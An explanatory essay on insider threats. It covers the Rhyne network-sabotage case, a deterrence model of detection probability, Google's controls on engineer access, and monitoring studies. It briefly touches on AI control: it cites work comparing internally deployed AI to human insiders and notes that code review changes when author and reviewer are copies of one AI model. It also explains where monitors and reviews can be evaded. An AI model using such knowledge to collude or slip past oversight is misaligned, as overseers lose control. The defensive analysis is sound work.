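# Insider threats and the cost of being caught: how it decides which defences are worth paying for

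## Insiders, outsiders and the cost of being caught

An insider threat is the risk that someone with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or information will use that access to harm it, for instance by theft, fraud or sabotage. Employees and contractors already hold passwords and permissions that a stranger would have to steal, but their employer knows who they are and can usually find them. An insider who is caught may lose a job, a career or their liberty, while an anonymous attacker in another country can often try again. This difference affects how an organisation should spend its security budget, because some measures deter attackers and others block attacks.

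Daniel Rhyne, an infrastructure engineer, attacked his own employer's network and tried to pass as an outsider. On 28 September 2026 a federal judge in Trenton, New Jersey, sentenced Rhyne, 59, to 32 months in prison. Prosecutors announced the sentence in October without naming the company. Topping (2026), in *Messer North America engineer sentenced for New Jersey network sabotage*, reports that local press identified it as Messer North America, a supplier of industrial and medical gases.

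*United States of America v. Daniel Rhyne* (2024), the U.S. Department of Justice's criminal complaint, contains the FBI's account of the attack. At about 4 p.m. on 25 November 2023, the company's network administrators began receiving password-reset notices for one administrator account and hundreds of user accounts. They soon found that every other domain administrator account, which controls a whole Windows network, had disappeared. Forty-four minutes after the first notices, employees received an email from an outside address with the subject line "Your Network Has Been Penetrated". The sender demanded 20 bitcoin, then worth about $750,000, and threatened to shut down 40 servers a day for ten days if the company did not pay by 2 December. Rhyne's scheduled commands would also have changed administrator passwords on 254 servers and 3,284 workstations. Topping points out that those figures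 describe the plan, and that nobody has established how many machines he actually locked. The new password on the user accounts was "TheFr0zenCrew!", which reads like the name of a criminal gang.

Investigators used the company's own records to trace the commands to Rhyne despite the disguise. They found that the commands came from a hidden virtual machine, a simulated computer running on the company's network, and that his work account and laptop had opened it. Whenever someone browsed the web on the hidden machine, browsing on his laptop stopped. Door logs and security cameras showed him entering the building minutes before his account logged in. On 9 November, he entered at 6:55 a.m., the account logged in at 6:58, and 40 minutes later the laptop's user opened a spreadsheet of company passwords. When he was not at headquarters, the connections came from his home internet address. The email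 account used for the ransom demand had the same password as the hidden machine.

A good disguise would have reduced Rhyne's chance of being caught, because a company that believes a foreign gang has broken in looks for a foreign gang. It would not have reduced the punishment he faced if caught. The two charges to which he pleaded guilty carried maximum terms of five and ten years, however he had disguised the email, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey's *Former Employee of National Industrial Company Pleads Guilty to Crimes* (2026). His expected loss from failure, meaning the loss multiplied by the probability of suffering it, would therefore have fallen in proportion to his chance of being caught.

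Another insider, Maxwell Schultz, had more success with the same idea. After his employer dismissed him, the contractor broke back into its network and caused more than $860,000 in losses. He used another employee's account to mask the intrusion, which led to an investigation of the wrong person, according to *Former contractor sent to federal prison for hacking employer's network*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas. Schultz was sentenced to 24 months in federal prison.

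### Who counts as an insider

An insider is a person or system that an organisation has given access to its systems, premises or information. An outsider is an attacker who has no such access, or only the narrow access of an ordinary user, such as a customer with an online account.

Official definitions of an insider differ on borderline cases. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, covers anyone who "has or had" authorised access or inside knowledge, which includes former staff as well as contractors, vendors and repair workers. NIST's *insider*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, includes a definition that uses "an entity" where CISA uses "person", which leaves room for software. *Insight into Insiders and IT* (Homoliak, Toffalini and colleagues, 2018) collects nearly a dozen academic definitions. The most useful one here is by the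 computer scientist Matt Bishop, who defines an insider as a trusted entity with the power to break one or more rules of a security policy. On this view, the organisation gives the insider the ability to do harm along with the ability to do the job, and relies on the insider not to do harm.

Many definitions also include carelessness and accidents, which by most accounts cause a good deal of insider damage. The calculation below concerns deliberate harm. It has little bearing on someone who emails a file to the wrong address, because that person did not decide to attack.

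People with inside access can usually be punished for misusing it, but not always. A thief who steals an employee's password gains an insider's access while keeping an outsider's anonymity. Strangers who contribute code to a company's open-source software can also have access with little exposure to punishment. Adkins, Huska and Barnason class them as insiders in *Understanding Adversaries*, a chapter of a Google book on secure systems, although the company may never have met them and they may live on the other side of the world. An organisation choosing defences therefore needs to assess separately what each group of people can reach and what that group stands to lose.

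### Why fixed rules cannot do the whole job

Against ordinary users, a company can rely largely on rules that software enforces without human help. In *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gives the example of Facebook, where nothing a user types into the box for a new post should ever open another user's private messages. Facebook has far too many users for employees to watch them all, but each user needs only a few functions, so engineers can try to make those functions safe against every possible input.

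Some of Facebook's engineers need direct access to machines that hold user data, and others write the code that enforces the rules. An engineer can abuse an administrator's powers or slip something harmful into an update. Companies therefore rely on human judgement, for example by having a colleague read new code before it goes live, or by requiring a second person to approve a sensitive command, which is called multi-party authorization. This is practical because there are few engineers compared with users.

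Rhyne's methods show why it is hard to stop insiders with software alone. He changed passwords with "net user", a standard Windows command, and PsPasswd, a common administration tool. An infrastructure engineer might use either on any working day. A rule against changing passwords would have stopped the attack, but it would also have kept him from doing part of his job. Only his purpose distinguished the sabotage from maintenance, and the software could not detect that. In a classification that Homoliak and colleagues describe, the security researcher Steven Bellovin considers this misuse of legitimate access the hardest type of insider attack to detect, harder than bypassing a defence or exploiting a faulty one.

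Rules can still help against insiders. A company can give administrators a menu of pre-approved actions instead of unlimited control, and a tool that refuses to delete 13 administrator accounts in one morning would inconvenience almost nobody. But the more varied a person's work is, the more harmful actions a fixed rule must allow or the more legitimate work it must block. Shlegeris describes defences against insiders and outsiders as a spectrum, and human investigators also help catch outside hackers.

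### Trying again

Outsiders lack an insider's access, but their lower risk of punishment partly makes up for it. Adkins and colleagues list anonymity, location, ample time and the difficulty of prosecution among the things that can favour an attacker. Even when a company identifies who broke in, the attacker's government may refuse to extradite them, particularly if they were working for it. An outsider who fails can therefore study what went wrong and try again.

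Being able to try again greatly improves an attacker's odds. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success. An attacker who can fail without being identified, and can make 20 independent attempts, has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. An insider who is dismissed after the first failure has only a 10% chance. Shlegeris also has dismissal and arrest in mind when he writes that insiders have less ability to "iterate" against security measures.

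Adkins and colleagues hold that the strategies for detecting and limiting insider and outsider attacks are similar, since anyone with access to a system might turn out to be any type of attacker. This is largely right for preventive controls, which make a harmful act harder or impossible for whoever tries it. Examples are a locked door or a limit on how many accounts one person can delete. Detective controls, such as log review and audits, reveal the act and who did it. Their value depends heavily on who the attacker is, because it comes mostly from the prospect of consequences, and an attacker in an unreachable country expects none.

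### When an attempt pays

We can quantify this with a simple model. Let G be the attacker's gain if the attempt succeeds. Let L be the failure cost, which is what the attacker loses if caught, with prison and a ruined career converted into money. Let p be the detection probability, which is the chance that someone catches the attempt and traces it to the attacker. We assume for now that a caught attempt yields nothing.

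With probability 1 − p the attacker gains G, and with probability p the attacker loses L. On average, then, an attempt pays only if

(1 − p)G > pL.

Multiplying out the left side gives G − pG > pL. Moving pG across gives G > p(G + L), and dividing by G + L leaves

p < G/(G + L).

The fraction on the right is the deterrence threshold, the detection probability above which an attempt no longer pays.

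If an engineer could steal something worth $100,000 and would lose $900,000 in future pay, legal costs and liberty if caught, the threshold is 100,000/1,000,000, or 10%. An employer who catches one such attempt in eight therefore makes theft an expected loss for this engineer. For somebody with the same opportunity but only $1,000 to lose, perhaps an outsider who would have to abandon a rented server and open a new account, the threshold rises to 100,000/101,000, or 99%. Hardly any security team catches and identifies 99 attackers in 100, so detection will not deter this person. An insider whom no realistic detection probability would stop is called an undeterred insider. Such an insider may face a small failure cost, have already incurred it, or accept it.

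G has to be estimated as carefully as L. Rhyne asked for about $750,000, but he would gain that much only if the company paid. Suppose, for illustration, that he put his cost of failure at $2 million. If he was certain the company would pay, his threshold would be about 27%. If he thought there was a one-in-four chance it would pay, his expected gain would drop to $187,500 and his threshold to about 9%. A company known for refusing ransoms therefore deters some extortion even without better detection.

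The assumption that a caught attempt yields nothing is often wrong. A fraudster may have moved the money out of reach before the auditors arrive, and nobody can take back a secret that a competitor has read. If detection comes only after the attacker has secured a gain they will keep, they receive G in every case and lose L with probability p. The attempt is then worthwhile when G > pL, so the threshold for p becomes G/L.

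This makes little difference for the engineer with $900,000 to lose, since the threshold moves from 10% to about 11%. For the person with $1,000 to lose, G/L is 100, and because a probability cannot exceed 1, even certain detection would not deter them. The same is true whenever the attacker keeps a gain larger than the failure cost. Freezing a payment for a few days, so that a review can still reverse it, may then deter attackers more than a better review would.

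### Becker's economics of crime

The reasoning goes back to the economist Gary Becker, whose *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) treated breaking the law as an ordinary economic choice, in which a person commits an offence if its expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. On this account, people can become offenders because their benefits and costs differ from other people's, without having unusual motives. A footnote in the 1974 reprint (Becker, 1974) gives the expected utility of an offence as pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment in money terms and U converts money into satisfaction. Y appears in both terms because the offender keeps the income even if convicted. For someone indifferent to risk, the expression reduces to Y − pf, which corresponds to the G/L threshold. The G/(G + L) threshold adds the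 assumption that detection takes away the prize.

That addition matters for an old question in criminology, whether certainty of punishment deters more than severity. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe it does. In his model, a given percentage increase in the probability of punishment has a larger effect than the same increase in the punishment only if offenders like risk. If detection also wipes out the gain, probability can have the larger effect even on offenders who don't like risk. The engineer above, facing a detection probability of 8%, expects to gain $92,000 − $72,000 = $20,000 from an attempt. Raising the failure cost by a quarter would cut that expected gain to $2,000, while raising the detection probability by a quarter, to 10%, would cut it to zero.

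Employers should find this encouraging, because they have more control over detection than over punishment. Becker showed that if offenders are risk-neutral, a society could save money by catching very few of them and punishing them very harshly, since police and courts are expensive and a rare but huge penalty deters as well as a common small one. A company cannot do this, because it can dismiss people and sue them, but courts and legislatures decide on prison. For a given L, the company has to decide how much to spend on raising p and whether that money would be better spent on something else. Becker considered the same problem for governments and concluded that they should not try to stop every offence, because beyond some point enforcement costs more than the crimes it prevents.

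### Review or block

A hypothetical company faces one would-be attacker a year, and a successful attack would cost it $2 million. It can choose between two controls.

The first defence is log review, which costs $400,000 a year. Reviewers catch 15% of attempts in time to prevent the harm, and they identify the person responsible. The second is a technical block, which costs $1 million a year and stops 90% of attempts but doesn't reveal who made them.

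If the would-be attacker is the engineer with a 10% threshold, a 15% chance of detection deters the attack. The company avoids the full $2 million loss and, after paying for the review, is $1.6 million better off than with no control. If the insider is undeterred, the review saves only 15% of $2 million, or $300,000, which is $100,000 less than it costs.

The block deters neither of them. It doesn't identify attackers, so they lose nothing by failing, and even a one-in-ten chance of $100,000 makes an attempt worthwhile. But the block stops 90% of all attempts, which is worth $1.8 million, or $800,000 after subtracting its cost.

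| Control | Yearly cost | Net benefit, deterrable insider | Net benefit, undeterred insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log review | $400,000 | +$1,600,000 | −$100,000 |
| Block | $1,000,000 | +$800,000 | +$800,000 |

The company will seldom know which type of attacker it faces. Let u be the share of would-be attackers who are undeterred. On average the review is worth 1.6(1 − u) − 0.1u million dollars, or 1.6 − 1.7u. Although the review misses 85% of attempts, it is worth more than the block's 0.8 as long as u is below 0.8/1.7, about 47%. Between 47% and about 94%, the review is still better than no control but worse than the block.

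At these prices, the company should buy either the review or the block, but not both. Together they cost $1.4 million. Against an insider who can be deterred, buying both yields a net benefit of $600,000, compared with $1.6 million for the review alone. Against an insider who isn't deterred, the review catches only 15% of the few attempts that get past the block, so buying both yields $430,000, compared with $800,000 for the block alone.

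The 47% break-even share depends on when reviewers find attacks and how often attacks occur. If they find attacks only after the damage, catching an undeterred insider saves nothing, and the review loses its whole $400,000. The break-even share then falls to 40%. (The engineer, who would now keep the gain, has a threshold of 11% and still makes no attempt.) The frequency of attacks matters more. The $2 million figure is plausible. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) cites industry research in which 41% of organisations put the cost of their most serious insider incident between $1 million and $10 million. But few companies can expect an incident that serious every year. With one would-be attacker every two years, the block loses $100,000 a year on average. The review still gains $600,000 a year if all of them are deterrable, and it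 pays for itself as long as fewer than about 71% are undeterred.

Repeated attempts also weaken the case for the block. Its 90% success rate applies to a single attempt, and anyone it stops but doesn't identify can try again. If attempts are independent, at least one of two succeeds 19% of the time, and at least one of seven succeeds more than half the time, at which point the block no longer covers its cost. Attempts are seldom fully independent, since a block that stops a trick once tends to stop it again. Even so, a preventive control that raises no alarm gives insiders some of the freedom to experiment that outsiders have, and a cheap alert on blocked attempts would remove much of it.

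Unlike the example, GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the rulebook for US federal managers, emphasises giving priority to preventive controls. This is sensible where the harm is irreversible or so large that no manager would rely on fear of dismissal to prevent it. If the harm in the example were $20 million instead of $2 million and the costs stayed the same, the block would be the better buy once more than about 15% of would-be attackers were undeterred.

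### What the insider believes, and has to lose

The engineer stays honest because they think reviewers catch 15% of attempts, whatever the true rate. If staff believe the figure is 5%, below the engineer's threshold, the attempt goes ahead and the review produces a $100,000 loss even though it works as designed. A review that catches only 2% of attempts deters just as well as one that catches 15% if staff believe the rate is 15%, at least until someone gets away with it and colleagues hear. Secret monitoring can catch people, but it cannot deter anyone who does not suspect it. A company that pays for log review should therefore make sure that staff know about it. There is evidence that staff respond to how closely an employer watches them.

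Rhyne seems to have misjudged p. Three days before the attack, someone using the hidden machine searched the web for how to clear all Windows logs from the command line, so he evidently knew that logs could expose him. He may not have thought about the door cameras, or about what his own laptop recorded while he worked on the hidden machine. Becker's approach requires offenders to respond, roughly and on average, when they think the odds have changed, but they don't need to know the actual odds or calculate quickly. A company can influence their view of the odds only indirectly.

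The failure cost varies from person to person too. Becker observed that a prison sentence of a given length costs more to people who could earn more outside. In the example, a 15% detection probability deters anyone with $100,000 to gain whose failure cost is above about $567,000. A senior engineer with years of high pay ahead may be well above that threshold, while a temporary worker may not reach it. Raising the detection probability to 20% lowers the threshold to $400,000. The company therefore has partial control over the undeterred share, since a better review moves some people from one column of the table to the other.

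What an insider stands to lose by being caught also changes over time. Cameron Curry, a contractor at the software company Brightly, stole company data and employee information and used it to threaten the firm as his six-month contract was ending, according to CyberScoop's *Tech contractor for Brightly Software sentenced to 2 years in prison*. If he had been dismissed, he would have lost a job that was about to end anyway. He obtained $7,540.92 and received two years in prison, so presumably he hoped for far more money or did not expect anyone to trace him. Schultz had already lost his job when he attacked, so prison was the main thing he still had to fear if his employer discovered him.

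A company can thus expect less from detective controls when an employee leaves, but cancelling the leaver's passwords takes an administrator only a few minutes and works just as well on someone who doesn't fear being caught. CISA's revised guide to insider threats has new advice on the period around involuntary or contentious departures, according to SecureWorld. Topping recounts the case of Ezekiel Dean Potter, a former IT employee of an Iowa school district, who still had working credentials after leaving. He used them to delete accounts and revoke staff access, causing outages that suspended classes for several hours in January 2025.

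## How Google limits what its own engineers can do

Some Google engineers help run services that billions of people use, and the company has described in detail how it limits the damage they could do. Much of that detail is in *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, a 2020 book by Google staff that includes the chapter on adversaries cited earlier. Google has since published documentation of its newer controls. Because all of this comes from Google, it is better evidence of how the company designed its defences than of how well they work.

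*Design for Least Privilege*, by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, asks engineers to imagine wanting to do something evil at work, and to consider what they could damage, whether anyone would notice, and whether they could cover their tracks. Its main recommendation is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task needs, and only for as long as needed.

Limiting engineers' access becomes more urgent as a company grows. *Zero Touch Prod*, by Google engineers Czapiński and Wolafka (2019), assumes that 14 people take turns being on call for each service and that each of them has potentially dangerous access. With 100 services, that makes 1,400 people. If each has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that causes a major outage, the chance of at least one such outage among n people is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 1.4% for a single team and more than 75% for all 1,400.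 The same calculation applies to sabotage. If each of the 1,400 had a one-in-10,000 chance of turning on the company in a given year, the chance of at least one saboteur that year would be 13%.

### Listing possible attacks

Adkins and colleagues use a simple table to work out what insiders might do, building each scenario by taking one option from each row. They say the table also works as a card game.

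| Part of the scenario | Options |
|---|---|
| Role | Engineering, operations, sales, legal, marketing, executives |
| Motive | Accident, negligence, compromise by someone else, money, ideology, retaliation, vanity |
| Action | Data access, theft, deletion, modification, injection (such as planting code), leaks to the press |
| Target | User data, source code, documents, logs, infrastructure, services, financial records |

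The table yields 1,764 combinations, though many make little sense. It lists accidents among the motives because a control that stops a malicious deletion often stops a mistaken one too. In one of the book's examples, an engineer who resents a poor performance review plants a backdoor (a hidden way in) to steal user data.

Another combination is an operations engineer deleting user data in retaliation. Suppose an engineer who helps run a photo-storage service is passed over for promotion and decides to delete customers' albums. Barrett and colleagues count removing corrupted user data among ordinary maintenance tasks, so a malicious command can look the same as a legitimate one, as with Rhyne's password changes.

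### One request, step by step

Suppose a fault has corrupted one customer's albums and the engineer must remove the damaged files. At many companies, the engineer would log in to the server and type commands. Google's engineers once did this too, using SSH, a standard program for controlling a machine remotely. But anyone with full command-line access can also delete every other customer's albums or copy credentials for later use.

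Barrett and colleagues recommend replacing that general access with small administrative interfaces that each accept a few well-defined commands. In their example, a program updates the settings of a company's web servers. If the program has full command-line access, anyone who steals its credentials can shut the servers down or read their data. A small interface could be limited to accepting a settings file, checking it and restarting the server. For the photo service, the equivalent would be a command that removes damaged files from one named account.

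Small interfaces also produce better logs. An auditor can see what happened from an entry recording that an engineer removed damaged files from a particular account, but can learn very little from one recording that the engineer opened a command line. Recording everything typed helps less than one might expect, because, as Barrett and colleagues warn, a knowledgeable insider can easily get around many of the tools that do this.

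Google routes such commands through safe proxies, programs that stand between the engineer and the machine. A case study in the book describes how one of them, the Tool Proxy, handles a command to stop a running program. The engineer types the usual command with the proxy's address in front. The proxy logs the request and checks that the engineer belongs to a group of administrators. Once someone in a separate group of senior administrators approves the command, the proxy runs it and returns the result. Engineers can bypass the proxy only in emergencies, because the servers otherwise refuse direct connections.

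The engineer may also have to justify the request. Google prefers a structured justification, such as a ticket or case number, to a written explanation, because software can check it. When a support worker opens a customer's payment details, for instance, a program can confirm that the case number belongs to that customer. A ticket about one customer's damaged albums would therefore not justify touching anyone else's. The hostile engineer could invent a ticket, but that would leave a false record in their name.

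The next defence is multi-party authorization, which requires a second person's approval. It is more useful when the interface allows only a few specific actions, because the approver can tell what will be done. A colleague who approves the removal of damaged files from one account knows what will happen, but one who approves an hour of unrestricted access knows who will have it and not what they will do.

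When no existing command will do the job, an engineer can ask for temporary membership of the group that runs the service, according to Google's documentation of its production controls, last updated in June 2024. Engineers on the team are eligible to join but do not have the group's powers from day to day. Another authorised person must approve the request, and membership typically lasts less than a day. An engineer therefore cannot keep the access granted for a repair and misuse it months later, for example after being passed over for promotion. A stolen password also usually gives the thief much less access than it once would have.

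Google adds conditions when staff need to see its cloud customers' data. According to its document on privileged access, updated in February 2025, staff must use a trusted device and a physical security key, and some customers have arranged to approve each request themselves. During an outage, engineers can go ahead without the customer's approval, but Google still logs and audits what they do. Software scans the logs for signs of misuse, and security teams separate from the engineers investigate suspicious cases and refer extreme ones to law enforcement.

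### Emergency access and the weekly review

These checks could make an emergency worse. If a faulty update locks everyone out, engineers need a way in to repair it. Companies therefore provide breakglass access, which bypasses the normal limits and is named after fire alarms kept behind glass. The company records each use and reviews it afterwards. Barrett and colleagues recommend testing this access regularly and restricting it to the engineers who keep services running. For some systems, they would also allow it only from particular rooms with extra physical security.

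Google's later rules are stricter than the book's general description. For its most security-critical services, such as those that manage identity and access, even emergency access needs another person's approval, except when Google's own controls have locked it out. Google keeps the keys for these lockouts offline, on tamper-resistant hardware, and records a complete transcript whenever someone uses them.

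For other services, the hostile engineer could declare an emergency to gain access, and the main safeguard is the review afterwards. Google usually leaves the review of this emergency, or "breakglass", access to the engineer's own team, which might go through the previous week's cases at its regular meeting. Teammates know the work well enough to recognise even well-disguised abuse. They might notice that a colleague keeps using emergency access to reach something the job doesn't require.

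Reviewing emergency access works only if emergencies are rare. Suppose a team has time to examine six cases a week properly, and recognises 80% of the abuses it examines. If engineers use emergency access six times a week, the team catches 80% of abuses. If they use it 60 times a week, the team can examine only one case in ten, and the chance of catching an abuse falls to 8%. That is below the 10% needed to deter the engineer in the earlier example. The team could skim all 60 cases instead, but then it would be more likely to miss an abuse. *Deploying Code*, by Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues, raises a similar concern that reviewers may be unable to tell malicious use from legitimate use if there are too many breakglass events.

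The review also helps keep breakglass access rare. When engineers repeatedly need it for the same task, a safe command for that task is usually missing. Once someone builds the command, those cases disappear from the weekly list. Google now grants special access to its most sensitive services so rarely that a security team audits every grant.

Teammates may be friends of the person they are auditing, so Google also runs a central audit team, mainly to find outside attackers who move from one team's systems to another's. That team can set tripwires, alerts that few employees know about. Like other secret monitoring, tripwires do little to deter insiders, but they may catch one who has learned how to satisfy teammates at the weekly meeting.

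### Checking the code before it runs

An engineer who cannot delete the albums directly might alter the photo service's software so that it deletes them a month later. Google's main defence against this is Binary Authorization for Borg. Borg is the system that assigns Google's programs to machines, and a binary is a program in the form a computer runs. In Google's description of the check, last updated in May 2024, a chain of evidence links the code an engineer writes to the program that runs.

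The chain starts with code review. At least one engineer other than the author has to approve most changes, and the owners of the affected system have to agree. A separate, locked-down system then turns the approved code into a program. It also issues a signed certificate that identifies the code it used, along with a digital fingerprint of the finished program. If anyone later alters the program, the fingerprint no longer matches.

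When someone asks Borg to start the program, software compares the certificate with the rules for that service. Borg issues the credentials needed to reach user data only if the program passes. An engineer who has permission to run the photo service therefore can't use it to give a private version access to user data. The same checks cover the program's settings, and changing the rules for a service requires a code change that another engineer has to review. At least once a day, software rechecks running programs and alerts the owners of any that no longer comply.

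Before Google had such a check, Czapiński and Wolafka explain, the engineers who ran a service could start any program with any settings. Even with the check, they point out, an engineer acting alone could shut a service down or return it to an old version with a known security flaw, since a colleague had properly reviewed that version at the time. Google needed the safe proxies, which require a second person's approval, to deal with this.

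The check has other limits. In an emergency, a developer can override it and run unreviewed code after giving a reason. The system then notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service, and logs a snapshot of the code. Google also makes exceptions where review before each run is impractical, such as for the repeated small changes involved in developing machine-learning code, and uses other controls instead. Code review itself fails if the reviewer misses a well-hidden flaw, and Spradlin and colleagues acknowledge that it offers no protection if the reviewer colludes with the author. Collusion takes a different form when the author and reviewer are copies of the same AI model.

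### Which controls rely on fear

Some of the controls prevent harm, some detect it and some repair it. They also differ in how well they work against an engineer who no longer cares about being caught.

| Control | Main function | Against an engineer who does not fear discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Small administrative interface | Prevents | Works as well as before |
| Time-limited access | Prevents | Works as well as before, outside the approved period |
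| Structured justification | Prevents and detects | Stops requests without a matching ticket; a false ticket may get through |
| Multi-party authorization | Prevents and deters | Works only if the approver notices the problem |
| Binary Authorization for Borg | Prevents; the daily check detects | Stops unreviewed code, unless the engineer uses the emergency override |
| Logs and investigation | Detects | Helps only if someone reacts before the harm is complete |
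| Weekly breakglass review | Detects | Comes too late to prevent the harm |
| Backups and rollback | Repairs | Works if the engineer cannot also destroy the backups |

Multi-party authorization lets an approver refuse a harmful request, and having to show the request to a colleague may deter an insider from making it. Barrett and colleagues include this deterrence among its benefits, since employees who attempt something malicious risk disciplinary action.

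The two effects call for different amounts of care from the approver. Suppose approvers recognise and report only one harmful request in eight. That is enough to deter an engineer with a 10% threshold, but an engineer who has stopped caring about the consequences makes the request anyway and succeeds seven times in eight. So a company that worries mainly about employees with careers to protect can tolerate fairly casual approvers, while one that expects undeterred insiders needs approvers who read every request closely. In both cases, refusal has an advantage over the silent technical block in the earlier example, because it identifies the person who asked and so prevents them from quietly trying again.

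Adkins and colleagues warn that attackers "aren't always afraid of being caught". They mainly mean attackers beyond the reach of the law, but the warning also applies to some of their insider scenarios. In one, a stranger threatens an engineer's family to get a website's encryption keys. The prospect of disciplinary action would hardly matter to that engineer. Small interfaces and time limits would still work, because they restrict what the engineer can hand over.

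Google first built a central system that logged SSH use and fed the commands into software that looks for malicious behaviour. It found this useful but concluded that detection is "inherently reactive" and that people can evade it. Google then turned to prevention, replacing most staff's command-line access to production machines with small interfaces and approved commands.

Some measures that are effective against outsiders do little against insiders. For example, Google can ask an engineer to confirm a risky command on a separate, well-protected phone. This hinders a hacker who has taken over the engineer's computer, but a hostile engineer can confirm their own command. Barrett and colleagues therefore say that this measure alone gives no protection against insider threats, and they suggest combining it with a second person's approval.

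When the other controls fail, engineers have to repair the damage. *Design for Recovery*, by Joyner, McCune and colleagues, covers damage done by malicious insiders with privileged access, as well as by accidents and faulty hardware. After a bad change, engineers usually begin by rolling the system back to the last version that worked. But an old version may contain a security flaw that the company has since fixed, so *Design for Recovery* suggests keeping a list of versions that nobody may restore.

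Good backups can also make an attack less attractive. If the company can restore every deleted album by the next morning, the resentful engineer gets little revenge for the same risk of prison. In the earlier model, backups reduce the gain, G, as well as the damage. They don't protect against theft, since restoring a file does not remove the thief's copy.

### What the controls cost

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that these limits have drawbacks. Engineers lose time waiting for someone to approve a request. Detailed access rules are hard to manage, and a company needs good tools just to work out who can reach what. Proxies need maintenance, and if one fails, it can cut engineers off from the systems behind it. A mistake in a proxy's rules may let unauthorized people through or block authorized ones.

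Google runs several copies of each proxy and provides templates for the rules. Harmless commands, such as listing how much memory a program uses, can go through without approval. When the system refuses a request, it can give the engineer a reference number to take to the support team, or instructions for fixing the problem. It gives less detail to people with little access, because an explanation of the refusal could help an attacker. If the approval service breaks down, Czapiński and Wolafka say engineers should contact the team that runs it, or give a reason and proceed without approval, which should alert the security staff.

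Social pressure is harder to prevent through engineering. A junior engineer may not feel able to refuse a request from a manager, especially one standing beside the desk. Barrett and colleagues suggest letting the approver refer the case to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of approvals. They say multi-party authorization has little value unless people can say no. Adkins, Valchev and colleagues, in *Building a Culture of Security and Reliability*, add that companies should write down the grounds for refusing a request, so that a refusal looks less personal. They would not exempt anyone from review for being senior, and they would let reviewers decline when they don't know enough to judge. However, referring a case afterwards can't undo the harm if the approved command has already deleted the albums.

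A company can also introduce the controls gradually. Adkins and colleagues suggest making justifications optional at first, then showing error messages for poor ones, and locking people out only once most staff are giving good ones. They call it a myth that better security has to create friction. That seems too optimistic, given how much of their book's advice is about reducing friction.

The strongest argument that the controls are worth their price is that they reduce outages. Google estimates that it could have prevented about 13% of the outages it evaluated, or made them less serious, with Zero Touch Prod, its programme for replacing direct human access with automation, software checks and audited emergency access. Czapiński and Wolafka report that the savings from avoided outages were significantly higher than the cost of adopting the programme, even without counting any protection against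 insiders.

This changes the earlier calculation for preventive controls. The $1 million block in that example lost $100,000 a year if a would-be attacker appeared only every second year. If it also prevented accidental outages costing $300,000 a year, it would gain $200,000 a year. Few companies have as many outages to avoid as Google, and Spradlin and colleagues accept that the most advanced checks on software may not make sense for a small organisation that faces little risk from insiders.

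### Limiting the damage from any one role

Phil Venables, a longtime security executive in finance, has proposed that a company should limit what its staff can do until no role allows more damage than the organisation can tolerate. To apply this rule, the company asks what the worst person in each job could do if they did not care about being caught.

For the photo service, suppose an engineer acting alone can delete at most 200 accounts an hour, and someone responds to an alarm within two hours. The engineer can then delete about 400 accounts before anyone intervenes. If the company has backups and can tolerate that loss, it doesn't need to know whether the engineer can be deterred. Otherwise, it can lower the hourly limit or require a second person to approve deletions. An engineer with unrestricted access might delete every account before the alarm sounded, so the company would be relying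 entirely on that person's good will or fear of punishment.

The rule also has to cover the people who run the controls. Otherwise, an engineer in charge of the proxies could get around every limit the proxies impose on others. In Czapiński and Wolafka's design, the engineers who maintain the proxies have to go through a proxy themselves.

Limits on engineers should also cover what they can read and copy. According to trial evidence reported in VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), the Google software engineer Linwei Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the material to his own computer. A jury convicted him in January 2026, and a judge threw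 out part of the conviction in August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

Controls on deleting data and running programs do little to stop an engineer from copying documents they are allowed to read. Google lets its engineers read widely, and Barrett and colleagues argue that broad access to source code helps engineers learn and fix problems outside their own area, and makes it harder for anyone to hide bad code. They recommend much tighter limits for highly sensitive data, to which nobody would have permanent access. Google has also experimented with warnings that appear when an employee tries to upload sensitive data to unapproved cloud storage. A warning may stop a careless employee, and a dishonest one learns from it that the company might be watching, but either can still go ahead with the upload.

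Ding may also have had less to fear from dismissal than most of his colleagues. While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and he later founded an AI company and became its chief executive.

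## What happened when employers changed how closely staff were watched

The deterrence model assumes that employees have some idea of how likely they are to be caught, and cheat less when that likelihood rises. Economists call such employees "rational cheaters". An employer can test this by changing how closely it watches its staff and measuring what they do. A few employers have let economists study the results.

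### False pledges at a call centre

In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002), Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues ran an experiment at a company whose staff telephoned people to ask for donations. An employee could claim a pledge that nobody had made, and the company checked by calling some of the supposed donors back. During the experiment, the company varied the monitoring while the callers worked as usual.

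A "significant fraction" of the employees acted as rational cheaters, making more false claims when monitoring was weaker. But a substantial proportion did not respond to the change. Whether people responded was related to how well they thought the company treated them in general.

The employees who didn't respond to the change in monitoring may include both people who would never invent a pledge and people who would do so whatever the risk. Only the second group are undeterred insiders. The share of staff who didn't respond is therefore a poor guide to the undeterred share in the earlier choice between log review and a technical block, which covered only would-be attackers.

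Because the company changed the monitoring on purpose, the results can't simply reflect managers checking hardest where they already suspected cheating, which is a common problem in studies of workplace surveillance.

### Theft software in restaurants

Pierce, Snow and McAfee's *Cleaning House* (2013) had far more data but no such experiment. It studied 392 restaurants, from five American chains, that installed software for spotting theft by staff. The records cover 22,150 waiters and bartenders between March 2010 and February 2012.

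The most common trick in the data is known in the trade as the wagon wheel. A customer pays for a soft drink. When someone at another table orders the same drink, the waiter uses the restaurant's computer to move the first drink to the new bill instead of entering a second one. The waiter then reprints the first customer's bill without the drink and pockets the difference. Other waiters wait until the customer has paid, then cancel the order as a mistake or mark the meal as free.

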